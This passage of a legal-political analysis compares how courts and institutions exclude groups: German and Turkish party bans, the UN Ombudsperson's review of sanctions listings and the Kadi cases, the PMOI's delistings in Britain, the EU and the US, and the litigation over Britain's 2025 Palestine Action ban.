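Refah's dissolution didn't remove its outlook from Turkish politics. Former members helped found the Justice and Development Party (AKP), which won the 2002 election. In 2008 six of the constitutional court's eleven judges voted to close the AKP too, one vote short of the required seven. The court cut the party's public funding instead.

### Who decides which politics is permitted

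The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen rejected this kind of self-defence in 1932, when the Nazis were close to power. He thought that a democracy that used force against the will of the majority was already no longer a democracy. A defender of Article 21 can answer that a majority that abolishes elections takes the choice away from every later majority. This seems right, but it justifies protecting only what people need to change their government and remain equal citizens. The German judges moved in this direction in 2017, when they limited the basic order to a few indispensable principles.

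Even a short list needs interpretation. The Cologne judges held that the AfD's proposed ban on minarets affected the human dignity of Muslims. Swiss voters added a ban on new minarets to their constitution in 2009, and Switzerland is still a democracy. The Swiss rule may well be unjust, and the Cologne judges may be right about German law, but a court that treats such a demand as evidence against a party takes a side on a question that people in free countries still dispute.

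Leaving the decision to elected politicians would be worse, because they compete with the party for votes. Judges at least have to hear the party, apply a fixed standard and give reasons, and under the German rule three of them can stop a ban. These safeguards work best against a weak or careless accusation and help less when the judges share a mistaken view of what democracy requires, because a party that rejects that view will struggle to persuade even three of them.

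## United Nations sanctions: from secret listing to an Ombudsperson

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court must hear a party before dissolving it. The United Nations (UN) Security Council, by contrast, lists people it associates with al-Qaida or Islamic State before hearing their case. Every country must then freeze their money and stop them from crossing its borders. Only after being listed can they ask an independent official, the Ombudsperson, to examine the case, and for the first ten years this office did not exist.

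### A list without a hearing

The list grew out of Resolution 1267, which the Security Council adopted in 1999 against the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan and were sheltering Osama bin Laden. According to the Algerian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Sanctions committees*, the measures began as an asset freeze and a limited air embargo on the Taliban, and later became an asset freeze, travel ban and arms embargo on named individuals and organisations. The Council extended the measures to bin Laden's associates in 2000, and the list expanded quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

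A committee with one member from each of the Council's 15 states decided whom to list. Any government could propose a name, and the committee added it unless a member objected within a few days. Nobody warned the person beforehand, which made sense because someone who expects a freeze will move the money. But the person got no hearing afterwards, and no independent body checked the evidence, much of which the proposing state could keep to itself.

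*The UN Security Council Ombudsperson*, an academic article, describes how the shift from sanctioning states to sanctioning individuals raised serious doubts about due process. A sanctioned government has diplomats to speak for it, but an individual may not.

Getting off the list was harder than getting on. A listed person had to persuade a government to take up the case, and then every member of the Committee had to agree. In 2003, Belgium had a couple, Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, listed before it had finished investigating them. The criminal case collapsed in 2005 and Belgium asked the Committee to remove them, but it couldn't withdraw its own accusation without the other members' consent, and the couple stayed on the list until 2009.

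### The Kadi cases

The Committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001, and the European Union (EU) froze his assets two days later. Kadi could not sue the Security Council, so he sued the EU institutions that had carried out its decision.

He lost at first. In 2005 the EU's lower court reasoned that member states must put their UN Charter obligations ahead of other treaties, so it could test the sanctions only against the few rules of international law that no state may set aside. It found no breach of those rules.

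The European Court of Justice overturned this in September 2008. The judges held that the EU regulation was an EU law like any other, and so had to respect fundamental rights even when it copied a UN decision. They did not claim any power over the Security Council. The EU had never told Kadi the evidence against him, so he could not defend himself and the judges could not check whether the freeze was lawful. They accepted that the authorities need not warn someone before freezing their assets, but required them to give the grounds at the same time or as soon as possible afterwards. They annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi, but kept the freeze in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the fault.

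The European Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the Committee, sent it to Kadi, received his comments and listed him again that November. Kadi sued again and won in the lower court in 2010. The Commission, the EU's member governments and Britain appealed. By the time the Court of Justice decided the appeal in July 2013, both the UN and the EU had delisted him, so the judgment mattered mainly for the rule it set.

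Under that rule, a court checks whether each stated reason is detailed and specific enough for the listed person to answer, and then whether the evidence substantiates it. The listing stands if at least one reason passes both tests and is enough by itself to justify it. The authorities bear the burden of proof, so the listed person does not have to disprove the reasons.

One allegation was that Kadi owned firms in Albania that had channelled money to extremists. The judges found this too vague, because it did not identify the firms, the extremists or the dates. Another was that people might have met at a Sarajevo bank connected with Kadi to plan an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia. This was specific enough to answer, but nobody had produced any evidence for it. The other reasons failed for lack of evidence too, and Kadi won.

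Requiring only one good reason is sensible, since a listing may be justified even if the people who made it also made mistakes. But it encourages accusers to add charges in the hope that one will hold. If a decider excludes a value system on ten grounds and nine of them fail, the decider should at least have to withdraw those nine publicly.

The judges also ruled that a court may consider evidence withheld from the listed person if security really prevents its disclosure, but must take into account that the person could not answer it. If the authorities will not show the evidence to the court either, the court must decide without it.

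### How the Ombudsperson's review works

The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson by Resolution 1904 in December 2009. Lang (2021), in *Non Judicial Adjudication in International Law*, writes that the Council acted grudgingly, in response to the first Kadi judgment, to save the sanctions regime. The first Ombudsperson was Kimberly Prost, a Canadian lawyer and judge.

A review begins when the Ombudsperson accepts a petition and passes it to the Committee. The Ombudsperson then gathers information for at least four months from the states that proposed the listing, the petitioner's home country, members of the Committee and a UN team of sanctions experts. This stage can be shorter if the proposing states do not oppose removal.

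The Ombudsperson then holds a dialogue with the petitioner, which lasts two months and can be extended to four. The Ombudsperson puts the allegations to the petitioner and usually travels to interview them. Richard Malanjum, a Malaysian judge who held the post until 2025, considered these interviews critical for judging a petitioner's credibility and state of mind. In one case security problems made direct contact impossible, so he spoke to a relative and a lawyer who had petitioned on the person's behalf.

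The Ombudsperson then writes a comprehensive report and presents it to the Committee in person. The report sets out the information and arguments and recommends keeping or removing the name. The *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) gives the dates for one successful petitioner, Yassine Chekkouri. The review began on 23 June 2023. Malanjum submitted the report in April 2024 and presented it in June, and the Committee removed Chekkouri's name on 23 August 2024, fourteen months after the review began.

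At first the Ombudsperson could not make a recommendation, and the Committee still needed unanimity to remove a name. Resolution 1989 changed both in 2011. Now, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the Committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep them. Without that agreement, any member can ask to refer the question to the Security Council, which has 60 days to decide, and the sanctions continue in the meantime. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it normally stays on the list.

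This reversal can make a large difference. Suppose a listed person is harmless and each of the 15 members is 95% likely to see this, independently of the others. Under the old rule, the chance that all 15 would agree to removal was only about 46% (0.95^15). Under the new rule, all 15 would have to make the same mistake to keep the person listed. Allies often vote together, so their votes are not fully independent, but a single hostile government can no longer block a removal inside the Committee.

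The Ombudsperson may be wrong, and one friendly government may then protect someone who is dangerous. Referral to the Security Council guards against this, but it also brings back the politics that the new rule was meant to keep out, because the five permanent members have a veto there.

By 2024 the Committee had never overturned a recommendation, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson. Governments may have found the recommendations convincing, but an Ombudsperson worried about being overruled might also have been cautious in difficult cases. The dates of recent decisions fit the reversed rule. The Committee refused three petitions on the day the Ombudsperson presented the report, while two removals came about 60 days after the presentation, as expected if members had let the time run out.

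### Judging the person as they are now

The Ombudsperson asks whether there is sufficient information to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. This standard is lower than a criminal court's because the sanctions are meant to prevent support for terrorism and do not depend on a conviction. It still requires more than suspicion, since the information has to be credible and reasonably support the listing.

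The Ombudsperson considers whether that basis exists at the time of the review. If the aim is prevention, a person who broke with al-Qaida fifteen years ago should come off the list even if the Committee was right to add them. Malanjum explained in the 2024 report that the Ombudsperson relies only on what the review has gathered and assumes nothing about what the Committee knew at the time of listing. The Ombudsperson examines the evidence behind court judgments but doesn't treat the judgments as decisive, because the courts may have been answering a different question under a different standard.

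Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman whom French courts had imprisoned for his part in a violent Islamist gang of the 1990s, came off the list in February 2025. His removal does not show that the Committee lacked good reason to list him in 2003. The report on his case is confidential, so the public does not know what persuaded the Ombudsperson.

Sometimes the information does not show that the petitioner ever had a link to al-Qaida or Islamic State. Malanjum wrote that this is to be expected, because the Committee had not heard from the petitioner when it decided on the listing. Once the petitioner has given an explanation, states that want to keep the listing must answer it with further information, or at least explain why the original reasons are still valid. That puts most of the burden of proof on the accusers, but only after the petitioner has spent years under sanctions.

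Even then, the Ombudsperson's conclusion does not count as a finding that the Committee made a mistake. A wrongly listed person gets their money back without any official acknowledgement that the listing was wrong. Reviewers of an excluded value system would do better to ask both whether the exclusion is justified now and whether it ever was. The first answer decides whether the outlook can return, and the second affects what the institution owes the people it shut out and how far anyone should trust its next decision.

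### What the success rate measures

By 26 September 2024 the Ombudsperson had accepted 111 petitions, and 102 had completed the process. The Committee granted 71 and refused 31, a success rate of 70%. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025) lists 112 accepted and 105 fully processed by 28 March 2025, with 72 granted and 33 refused. The successful petitions had removed 67 people and 28 organisations from the list.

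The people who petition are not a random sample of those listed, so the success rate of about 70% does not mean that about 70% of the listings were wrong. Suppose 300 people are listed, 30 of them by mistake, and that 25 of those 30 petition, along with 15 people who have since left al-Qaida and 17 against whom there is still a good case. If the first two groups succeed and the third fails, 40 of the 57 petitions succeed, or 70%, even though only 10% of the listings were mistakes.

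The success rate could also understate how many listings are wrong. Malanjum found that many listed people did not know about the Office, and thought this might explain why so few had applied. If the people listed by mistake are the ones who have never heard of it, their cases are missing from the rate. A refused petitioner may also have been wrongly listed at first, if the evidence that now justifies the listing emerged later.

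The success rate has also fallen a great deal. By July 2016, the UN Office of the Ombudsperson had counted 50 successes in 62 cases (81%). By December 2021, it had counted 65 in 88 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2021), so 15 of the 26 cases in between succeeded (58%).

| Period | Petitions decided | Granted | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 to July 2016 | 62 | 50 | 81% |
| August 2016 to December 2021 | 26 | 15 | 58% |
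| December 2021 to March 2025 | 17 | 7 | 41% |

I suspect the people with the strongest cases applied first. But states may also have learned to supply better evidence, or later Ombudspersons may have applied the test more strictly, and 17 cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

The figures show that the Committee lifted sanctions on 72 petitioners only after an independent person asked for the evidence. This is a strong argument for review, even if most of those listings were justified when the Committee made them.

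### Where the process falls short

The Ombudsperson can't compel governments to answer. In the two cases that finished between late March and late September 2024, seven states never replied, and some that did reply gave only their opinion. In three cases over the following six months, only one state failed to reply. A state's silence can help the petitioner by leaving the accusation unsupported, but it hurts a petitioner whose best evidence is in that state's files.

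Some of the evidence is classified. By March 2025 the Office had made 22 standing agreements or arrangements with governments for access to such material, plus one for a single case. Without an agreement, a government may refuse to share the material or spend months negotiating terms while the deadlines run. The petitioner may not see this material, and no security-cleared lawyer argues the petitioner's side. The Ombudsperson therefore has to investigate the case, test the secret evidence on the petitioner's behalf and then judge it.

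Malanjum proposed several reforms in the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Letter dated 28 March 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (2024), and the Security Council adopted some of them that June in Resolution 2734. Petitioners now learn more about the reasoning because they receive the comprehensive report, with cuts only for security, instead of a summary. States that supplied information receive the report too, as soon as it goes to the Committee, so they can see how the Ombudsperson used their material.

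The petitioner's copy still arrives only after the Committee has decided. Chekkouri received it two weeks later. A petitioner therefore cannot use it to correct an error before the decision, but it could help with a repeat petition. Repeat petitions must contain additional information, and the Ombudsperson recently returned one that did not.

The public does not see the reports. Malanjum suggested publishing redacted versions when someone comes off the list, but acknowledged that governments might then share less information. When a name stays on the list, the Committee's published summary of reasons may still contain claims that the Ombudsperson has examined and found weak. Malanjum repeatedly asked the Committee to consider updating these summaries after each review.

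The Office's independence is weaker than its mandate suggests. The Ombudsperson works for the UN on a consultant's contract, which the UN's cash shortage has made less secure. Malanjum once had to cancel an interview with a petitioner because there was no money for the journey, although the interview took place later. There is no deputy to take over when the post is empty, as it was from 8 August 2017 to 24 May 2018 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2018). Malanjum also found it necessary to write that states should not try to influence or coax the Ombudsperson towards a particular result.

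Malanjum resigned in March 2025, effective that October. The UN has since appointed Vera Ngassa, who had been a prosecutor and judge in Cameroon for over 36 years, according to NEB's *Cameroonian born, Vera Ngassa appointed UNSC Ombudsperson*. The Office is temporary, and Resolution 2734 extended its mandate only to 17 June 2027 (United Nations, *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General*, 2024). The body whose decisions the Ombudsperson reviews therefore also decides whether the Office continues.

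Some critics think better funding and longer contracts would not be enough. A United Nations Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism noted that critics had often faulted the regime for lacking independent judicial review. According to the Charity & Security Network, Prost wrote to the Secretary-General in July 2015 about the Office's limited power. A court could order a removal and publish its reasons, and governments would find it harder to leave its judges without a budget. But no international court has this power over the Security Council, and the Council is unlikely to create one. In practice, the Ombudsperson has obtained for successful petitioners most of what a court could order, except public reasons and compensation.

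### Leaving the list by other routes

The Committee can also remove a name without a petition. In November 2025 the Security Council delisted Ahmed al-Sharaa, who had led the Syrian Islamist group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, overthrown the Assad government and become Syria's president. The Committee removed the group in February 2026 (Security Council Report, 2026). Governments had good diplomatic reasons for this, since they wanted to deal with the new Syria. But a listed person who has no army and governs no state has to prepare a petition and wait a year or more.

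New listings have almost stopped. Security Council Report cites France as saying that the Committee had added only one name in three years. Denmark, which chaired the Committee in 2025, warned that the list may lose its effect if it leaves out the current terrorist leaders. Adding a name still requires every member's consent, so the rule that once made it hard to get people off the list now helps to keep new names from being added. Removals continue, and Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026) reports that three more entries came off on 24 October.

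People on the UN's other sanctions lists cannot go to the Ombudsperson. The *United Nations Security Council Consolidated List* directs them to a separate office called the focal point, which passes requests and information between petitioners and governments. The reversed voting rule does not apply to these requests, so a single member of the relevant committee can still keep a name on the list. The same has been true for the Taliban, the original targets of Resolution 1267, since the Security Council moved them to their own list in 2011.

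## One organisation, three terrorist lists: the People's Mojahedin of Iran

Britain, the European Union and the United States each listed the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (PMOI), an exiled opposition group also known as the MEK, as a terrorist organisation. Britain removed it from its list in 2008, the European Union in 2009 and the United States in 2012. Because all three were judging the same group over roughly the same years, differences in procedure probably explain much of the difference in results.

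Opponents of the Shah founded the People's Mojahedin in 1965. It took part in the 1979 revolution but soon came into conflict with Ayatollah Khomeini's government. It moved to France and then, in 1986, to Iraq, where it fought against Iran. The EU's governments later blamed it for a bombing in June 1981 that killed more than a hundred senior members of the regime, and for assassinating Iran's president and prime minister that August. The group claimed responsibility for killing a senior Iranian general in 1999. American officials hold it responsible for killing US citizens in Tehran in the 1970s, which it denies.

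The group says a congress in Iraq decided in June 2001 to end all military action. In 2003 it handed over its weapons, including tanks and rocket launchers, to the American forces that had invaded Iraq. Sceptics replied that the group had little choice because those forces had surrounded it.

### Britain: what is the group doing now?

Under the Terrorism Act 2000, which the government also used to ban Palestine Action in 2025, the Home Secretary may proscribe an organisation only if he or she believes, on reasonable grounds, that it "is concerned in terrorism". That means committing terrorism, preparing for it, encouraging it or being "otherwise concerned" in it. Even if an organisation meets this test, the Home Secretary can decide not to ban it. Belonging to a banned organisation or inviting support for it is a crime.

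The organisation has no right to a hearing before the ban. Afterwards the organisation, or anyone the ban affects, can ask the minister to lift it. The minister has 90 days to answer, and an applicant who is refused can appeal to a tribunal, the Proscribed Organisations Appeal Commission. There the government has to give its reasons, summarise its evidence and disclose material that helps the other side. It can withhold secret evidence from the organisation, but the tribunal sees it, as do special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers arguing on the organisation's behalf.

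Britain banned the PMOI in March 2001. Two applications to lift the ban failed, and in 2003 the group withdrew its first appeal. Its solicitor later suggested that appealing to the Commission was effectively a charade. Thirty-five members of the two Houses of Parliament applied in June 2006, because the ban stopped them from supporting the group. A Home Office minister, Tony McNulty, refused after 80 days in a letter that civil servants had drafted for him. He accepted that the attacks had stopped, but wanted the group to renounce terrorism clearly and publicly and to surrender its weapons voluntarily.

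The 35 appealed, and in *Lord Alton of Liverpool & Others v Secretary of State* (2007) the Proscribed Organisations Appeal Commission called the refusal perverse, meaning that no reasonable minister could have made it. McNulty had asked whether the group had shown that it had given up violence for good, when the test under the Act was whether it was involved in terrorism at the time. His conditions were also almost impossible to meet. The Americans had already disarmed the group, so it could never disarm voluntarily, and he was unlikely to believe any renunciation because he distrusted its statements.

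The Commission did not much trust the group either. It complained of propaganda and shifting evidence, and held that a minister could reasonably disbelieve the story about the 2001 congress. But the appeal did not depend on that story. The group had carried out no attacks since August 2001, or May 2002 at the latest. It had lost its weapons in May 2003, and nobody had found any sign that it was rearming or training fighters. A respondent that nobody believes can still win if the test concerns things outsiders can observe.

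One piece of evidence shows why it helped to let an opponent challenge the government's case. A Foreign Office official, Benjamin Fender, cited a newspaper report that Maryam Rajavi, one of the group's leaders, had declined to rule out armed intervention at a press conference in 2006. A member of the House of Lords who had attended did not remember anyone asking her about it. Officials had not tried to assess whether the report was reliable, and it had played no part in the original decision. The Commission suspected that Fender had gone looking for evidence to support the decision after it was made.

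In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Lord Alton of Liverpool* (2008), the Court of Appeal refused the government permission to appeal. The judges agreed that a group is still concerned in terrorism if it keeps a military capacity and has paused its violence for tactical reasons. A group that has no such capacity and is not trying to acquire one falls outside the Act, even if its leaders might return to violence. The judges also read the closed material and said it reinforced their conclusion. Britain lifted the ban in June 2008.

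This test is hard to meet for accusers who rely on predictions. Britain can accept that difficulty, and Germany can tolerate a weak party, because in both countries the government can act again if the danger grows.

### The European Union: three annulments

The EU keeps its own terrorist list, separate from the UN list that Kadi challenged. Before a person or group can be listed, a national authority, normally a judicial one, must have convicted them of terrorism, or opened an investigation or prosecution based on serious and credible evidence. The Council, which represents the member governments, must then agree unanimously, and it must review every name at least once every six months.

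The Council listed the PMOI in May 2002 and kept it on the list for more than four years without giving reasons. In *Organisation des Modjahedines du peuple d'Iran v. Council* (2006), the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) found that the group had never received the evidence against it. The judges could not tell with certainty which national decision the listing was based on. They accepted that a first freeze has to come as a surprise, but the group's money was already frozen when the Council renewed the listing. The Council therefore had to disclose any new evidence and let the group respond before each renewal.

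After the annulment, the Council sent the group a statement of reasons in January 2007 that relied on the British ban, considered its reply and listed it again that June. The Court of First Instance (2008) upheld the new listing because the Council had now followed the procedure and the British ban was still in force. If the Council had been right about the group, this would have been a good outcome, since it corrected the procedural fault and kept the freeze in place. But a hearing could do little for the group while the Council was entitled to rely on a British decision that nobody had yet overturned.

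That changed with the Commission's ruling in November 2007. The Council renewed the listing three weeks later, noting only that the Home Secretary was trying to appeal. The court annulled the renewal because the Council had not explained why the freeze was still justified despite the British tribunal's findings.

By then the Council had listed the group again, in July 2008, three weeks after Britain lifted its ban. The new basis was a Paris investigation dating from 2001, which France had supplied. The Court of First Instance rejected it in *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v Council* (2008), one day after the hearing. The Council had again failed to show the group the new material before listing it, although more than two months had passed since the British appeal failed. The investigation concerned individuals suspected of belonging to the PMOI, and nobody had explained why their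 alleged acts should count against the organisation. The claim that French judges had serious and credible evidence was the French foreign ministry's own conclusion.

France also refused to show the court part of a document it had circulated to other governments. The judges held that the Council may not base a freeze on information that a member state withholds from the court reviewing the freeze. The Court of Justice later ruled similarly in Kadi's case. This seems the right minimum standard for any exclusion.

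Listing required unanimity, so Britain could have blocked it, but Britain abstained even though British judges had just cleared the group. A minister told the House of Lords that governments had to accept or reject the whole list, and that rejecting it would have left Europe with no listed terrorists. The Council replied that any government could object to a single name, and the court found no evidence to the contrary. Whoever was right, a procedure for excluding value systems should require a separate vote on each one.

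The Council removed the group from its terrorist list on 26 January 2009. France appealed and lost in December 2011. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Der Gerichtshof weist das Rechtsmittel Frankreichs gegen das Urteil des Gerichts zurück* (2011), the Council had violated the group's rights of defence by not giving it the reasons before the decision.

### The United States: a right to answer, but no date for a reply

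The US listed the PMOI in 1997. Under the foreign terrorist organisation statute, the Secretary of State may designate a foreign group that engages in terrorism, or retains the capability and intent to do so, if it threatens American citizens or national security. Designation freezes the group's assets in the US and, as Lawfare's *Court Gives State Department Deadline to Resolve FTO Status of Iranian Group* notes, exposes people to prosecution for giving it material support.

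The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, checks only whether the Secretary's file contains substantial support for a designation. In 1999 it rejected the group's first challenge. The judges held that a foreign organisation without property or presence in the US had no constitutional right to due process, and they expressly declined to say whether the material in the file was true. They also refused to review the finding that the group threatened national security, because they regarded it as a political question.

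In 2001 the court changed its view of the group's rights, because an allied body that the State Department treated as the same organisation had an office and a bank account in Washington. The court required the Secretary to give notice, show the group the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing, normally before designating it. But the judges left the designation in force while the Secretary corrected the procedure. The Secretary renewed it, and in 2003 the court upheld the renewal, noting that the group had admitted to attacks. Classified evidence went only to the judges, with no equivalent of Britain's special advocates.

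Until 2004 a designation expired after two years unless the Secretary renewed it. Congress then made designations indefinite, which shifted the work of reopening a case from the government to the listed group. The group could petition for removal if it offered evidence that its circumstances had changed.

The PMOI petitioned on 15 July 2008. The statute gives the Secretary 180 days to rule, and the group's lawyer, Schneebaum (2011), acknowledged in *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran* that the refusal of 12 January 2009 was on time. However, the group saw the unclassified material only after the decision. In July 2010 the D.C. Circuit held that this violated due process and sent the case back, but again left the designation in place.

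Nothing followed for almost two years. The group returned to court, and in *In Re People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran* (2012) the D.C. Circuit gave Secretary of State Hillary Clinton four months to decide, after which the judges would set the designation aside themselves. The Iran Times reported that the judges had received no sufficient reason for the delay, but according to The Washington Times (2012) they refused the group's request for a 30-day limit. Clinton revoked the designation on 28 September 2012, a few days before the deadline.

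### Facts, disclosure and deadlines

| | Britain | European Union | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test | Reasonable belief that the group is concerned in terrorism now | A national decision based on serious evidence, and continuing grounds | Terrorism, or the capability and intent for it, plus a threat to the US |
| Decider | Home Secretary | Council, unanimously | Secretary of State |
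| What the group was told | Reasons, evidence summary and helpful material, on appeal | No reasons until 2007; the French material only after the 2008 decision | Unclassified file, but in 2009 only after the refusal |
| Secret evidence | Seen by the tribunal and special advocates | Partly withheld even from the court | Seen by the judges only |
| Time limit | 90 days to answer an application | Review every six months | 180 days, then four months by court order |
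| How it ended | Tribunal ordered removal | Council removed the group after a third annulment | Secretary revoked the designation |

The change in the group's conduct was necessary for all three results. If it had still been bombing Tehran in 2006, the British tribunal would have ruled against it, and the EU would have kept a valid British ban to rely on. But the group's conduct had changed by mid-2003, so that change does not explain why removal took another five years in Britain and nine in the US.

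The group won in Britain because of disclosure and full review. The American test resembles the British courts' reading of the British Act, since both require a capacity for violence as well as an intention. Yet the Secretary refused the American petition eight months after the British government had lost its case. She may have had different intelligence, but the British tribunal could examine everything and order the group's removal, while the American judges checked whether the file supported the decision and twice returned the case to the official who had compiled it.

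The EU's experience suggests that deadlines alone achieve little. The Council had to review the list every six months, and for years it renewed the entry. The American limit of 180 days produced a prompt refusal but did not cover the reconsideration that the court ordered in 2010. Because the designation stayed in force in the meantime, delay hurt the group badly but not the State Department. The 2012 order worked because the court would end the designation if the State Department did not decide within four months. Similarly, UN sanctions now lapse after an Ombudsperson recommends removal unless governments act in time. Such a rule will occasionally take a dangerous group off the list because an official was slow, which is a reason to allow four months instead of one.

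### Lobbying or law?

Many people attribute the American delisting to money and connections. Former officials and prominent politicians took payment for speaking in favour of it, and the Charity & Security Network reports that this led to a Treasury investigation into possible sanctions violations. Michael Mukasey, a former US attorney general, headed a group that filed a brief supporting the PMOI in the D.C. Circuit.

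The court order doesn't rule this explanation out. The judges required a decision but left its content to Clinton, who could have refused again with a better-documented decision. The State Department cited the group's renunciation of violence, the absence of confirmed attacks for more than a decade, and its cooperation in closing Camp Ashraf, its base in Iraq. Clinton had earlier told Congress that this cooperation would be a key factor. Closing the camp was a diplomatic aim, only loosely connected to whether the group was still a terrorist organisation. The department said it still had serious concerns about the group, including allegations that it had abused its own members.

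The timing weakens the case that lobbying prompted the decision. The campaign was well under way while the department delayed, and Clinton decided only when a court was about to take the decision from her. Most likely, the deadline determined when she decided, while lobbying and the situation at Camp Ashraf made it easier to decide in the group's favour. Separating these influences would require comparing the PMOI with groups that had also disarmed but lacked prominent supporters.

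Politics may also have helped to put the group on the lists. A columnist in The Washington Times noted that the 1997 designation came while President Clinton was trying to open talks with Iran. In Britain, the group's supporters alleged that ministers were using the ban as a bargaining chip in nuclear negotiations. The Proscribed Organisations Appeal Commission found no truth in this, but held that a minister may consider relations with Iran when deciding whether to ban a group that meets the test. British ministers may therefore weigh diplomacy only after the facts have been found to meet the test. The American Secretary of State considers the facts and diplomacy together, and the courts will not review the finding on national security, which leaves more room for influence.

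Even in Britain, the group needed allies to get a hearing. After two unsuccessful applications by the group itself, 35 parliamentarians, including a former law lord and five senior barristers, brought the successful appeal. The verdict rested on evidence that the Court of Appeal checked against the secret files, not on the parliamentarians' standing. But a disarmed organisation without allies in Parliament might never have brought the case, and could still be listed.

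## The ban on Palestine Action in Britain, 2025 to 2026

The People's Mojahedin won its case in Britain years after it had disarmed. In July 2025 the government used the same Terrorism Act to ban Palestine Action, a protest group that was still damaging property. Three High Court judges found the ban unlawful in February 2026, and five Court of Appeal judges found it lawful in June. The two courts agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about which ones mattered and how far to trust the minister.

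### From advice to ban

Huda Ammori co-founded Palestine Action in 2020. Its main target is Elbit Systems UK, whose parent company is Israel's largest military manufacturer, but it has also attacked banks, insurers and landlords that it believes help Elbit. Police figures in the High Court's judgment in *R(Ammori) v SSHD* (2026) show 385 actions since 2020, mostly crimes such as spray-painting or damaging buildings.

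The Act's definition of terrorism covers serious damage to property as well as serious violence, if the aim is to advance a political cause by influencing the government or intimidating the public. Government analysts thought three of the 385 actions met this definition: attacks on a Thales factory in Glasgow in 2022, on Instro Precision in Kent in June 2024 and on an Elbit site in Bristol that August. They reported that the Bristol intruders carried sledgehammers, axes and whips, and injured two police officers and a security guard.

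On 13 March 2025 the Proscription Review Group, which brings together officials and police, unanimously advised that the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, had grounds to ban Palestine Action and that the arguments favoured a ban. Counter-terrorism police complained that ordinary charges dealt with individual activists but not with the network's leaders, funding and planning. The written advice of 26 March acknowledged that there was no known precedent for banning an organisation over damage to property, and that a ban might inhibit lawful protest.

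Cooper had accepted the recommendation by 14 May but then asked for newer information. The reply in June listed 158 actions since the Bristol attack and classed 28 of them as causing significant damage, although an action could qualify simply because it needed a large police presence.

On 20 June three activists broke into RAF Brize Norton, an air force base, and sprayed red paint into the engines of two military aircraft. Cooper confirmed her decision the same day and announced it on 23 June. The House of Commons approved the order on 2 July and the House of Lords on 3 July. The same order banned two other organisations, so Parliament had no separate vote on Palestine Action. Critical Legal Thinking's *Reflections on the Proscription of Palestine Action* (2025) describes the opposition to the order from Lord Hain, an anti-apartheid activist. The ban took effect on 5 July.

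### Which court, and which question

Ammori sued in late June. A judge refused to suspend the ban while the case continued (Crummey, 2025, *The Principle of Legality, the Definition of ‘Terrorism’, and Palestine Action*). The government then argued that she should first ask it to delist the group and, if it refused, appeal to the Proscribed Organisations Appeal Commission, the tribunal that had cleared the People's Mojahedin.

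Ammori won this argument in the Court of Appeal in *Ammori -v- Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). The judges held that delisting is for deciding whether a group should stay on the list, most obviously when the group has changed, and that Parliament did not design it for challenging the original decision. She could therefore ask the High Court for judicial review, in which judges decide whether an official acted lawfully.

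The choice mattered to people facing prosecution. A successful delisting appeal helps only those convicted over conduct after the date when the government should have recognised that the group no longer belonged on the list. But Keenan and Smith (2026) explain in *Proscription, Proportion, and Palestine Action* that the pending charges fall away if the ban was unlawful from the start.

### The High Court: "not yet" serious enough

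Ammori compared Palestine Action to Gandhi's salt campaign and the American civil rights movement. The High Court rejected the comparison because people who practise civil disobedience act openly, show restraint and accept their punishment. Palestine Action had published an "Underground Manual" with instructions for forming secret cells, avoiding arrest and damaging buildings with a sledgehammer. Ammori called the manual's style tongue-in-cheek, but the judges thought the manual plainly invited people to commit crimes.

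The judges also refused to treat the three worst attacks as outliers, because Ammori had told them so little about how the group planned its actions. She did not dispute that the group met the legal test of being "concerned in terrorism", but argued that Cooper had a choice and should not have banned it.

Two of her arguments succeeded. One concerned the Home Secretary's published policy, which lists five factors to consider, such as the scale of a group's activities and the threat it poses to the UK, and allows for others. Cooper's advisers had relied heavily on the extra powers a ban would give the police. The judges held that those powers could not count as a factor, because the police gain them whenever any group is banned, while the policy was meant to identify the groups that particularly needed banning. Among legal scholars, Luo and Tan (2026), in *Non-Textual, Purposive Limits on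 Policy?*, thought the judges had misread the policy, while Lock (2026), in *In Defence of the Divisional Court’s Palestine Action Ruling*, supported the judges.

The other argument was that the ban was disproportionate, meaning that it restricted free speech and assembly more than its benefits could justify. The judges found the question difficult and allowed Cooper "some latitude", but they accepted the argument. They reasoned that very few of the group's actions amounted to terrorism, and that prosecutors could already charge those responsible with serious crimes, including aggravated burglary, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The terrorist acts had "not yet reached the level, scale and persistence" that would justify a ban. Keenan and Smith point out that the judges did not need to decide this question, since the breach of policy already made the ban unlawful.

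The judges left the ban in force while the government appealed, so supporting the group remained a crime.

### The Court of Appeal: four questions

The Court of Appeal's *Ammori v SSHD* (2026) reversed both findings on 15 June. The judges held that the policy's list of factors was open-ended and that a ban's usefulness varies. For example, a British ban achieves little if nearly all of a group's members live abroad. The open-ended reading seems more natural, because the policy introduces its five factors with the word "including". The judges also held that Cooper could consider everything the group did, because recruitment and fundraising help to predict future attacks.

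They then assessed proportionality afresh, using a test from a 2013 Supreme Court case about an Iranian bank, Bank Mellat. The government has to succeed on all four questions:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a basic right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to that aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have achieved the aim well enough?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the people whose rights it limits and the wider community?

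The first two caused little difficulty. The aims were national security and the rights of the people and companies under attack, and a ban would obviously disrupt the group.

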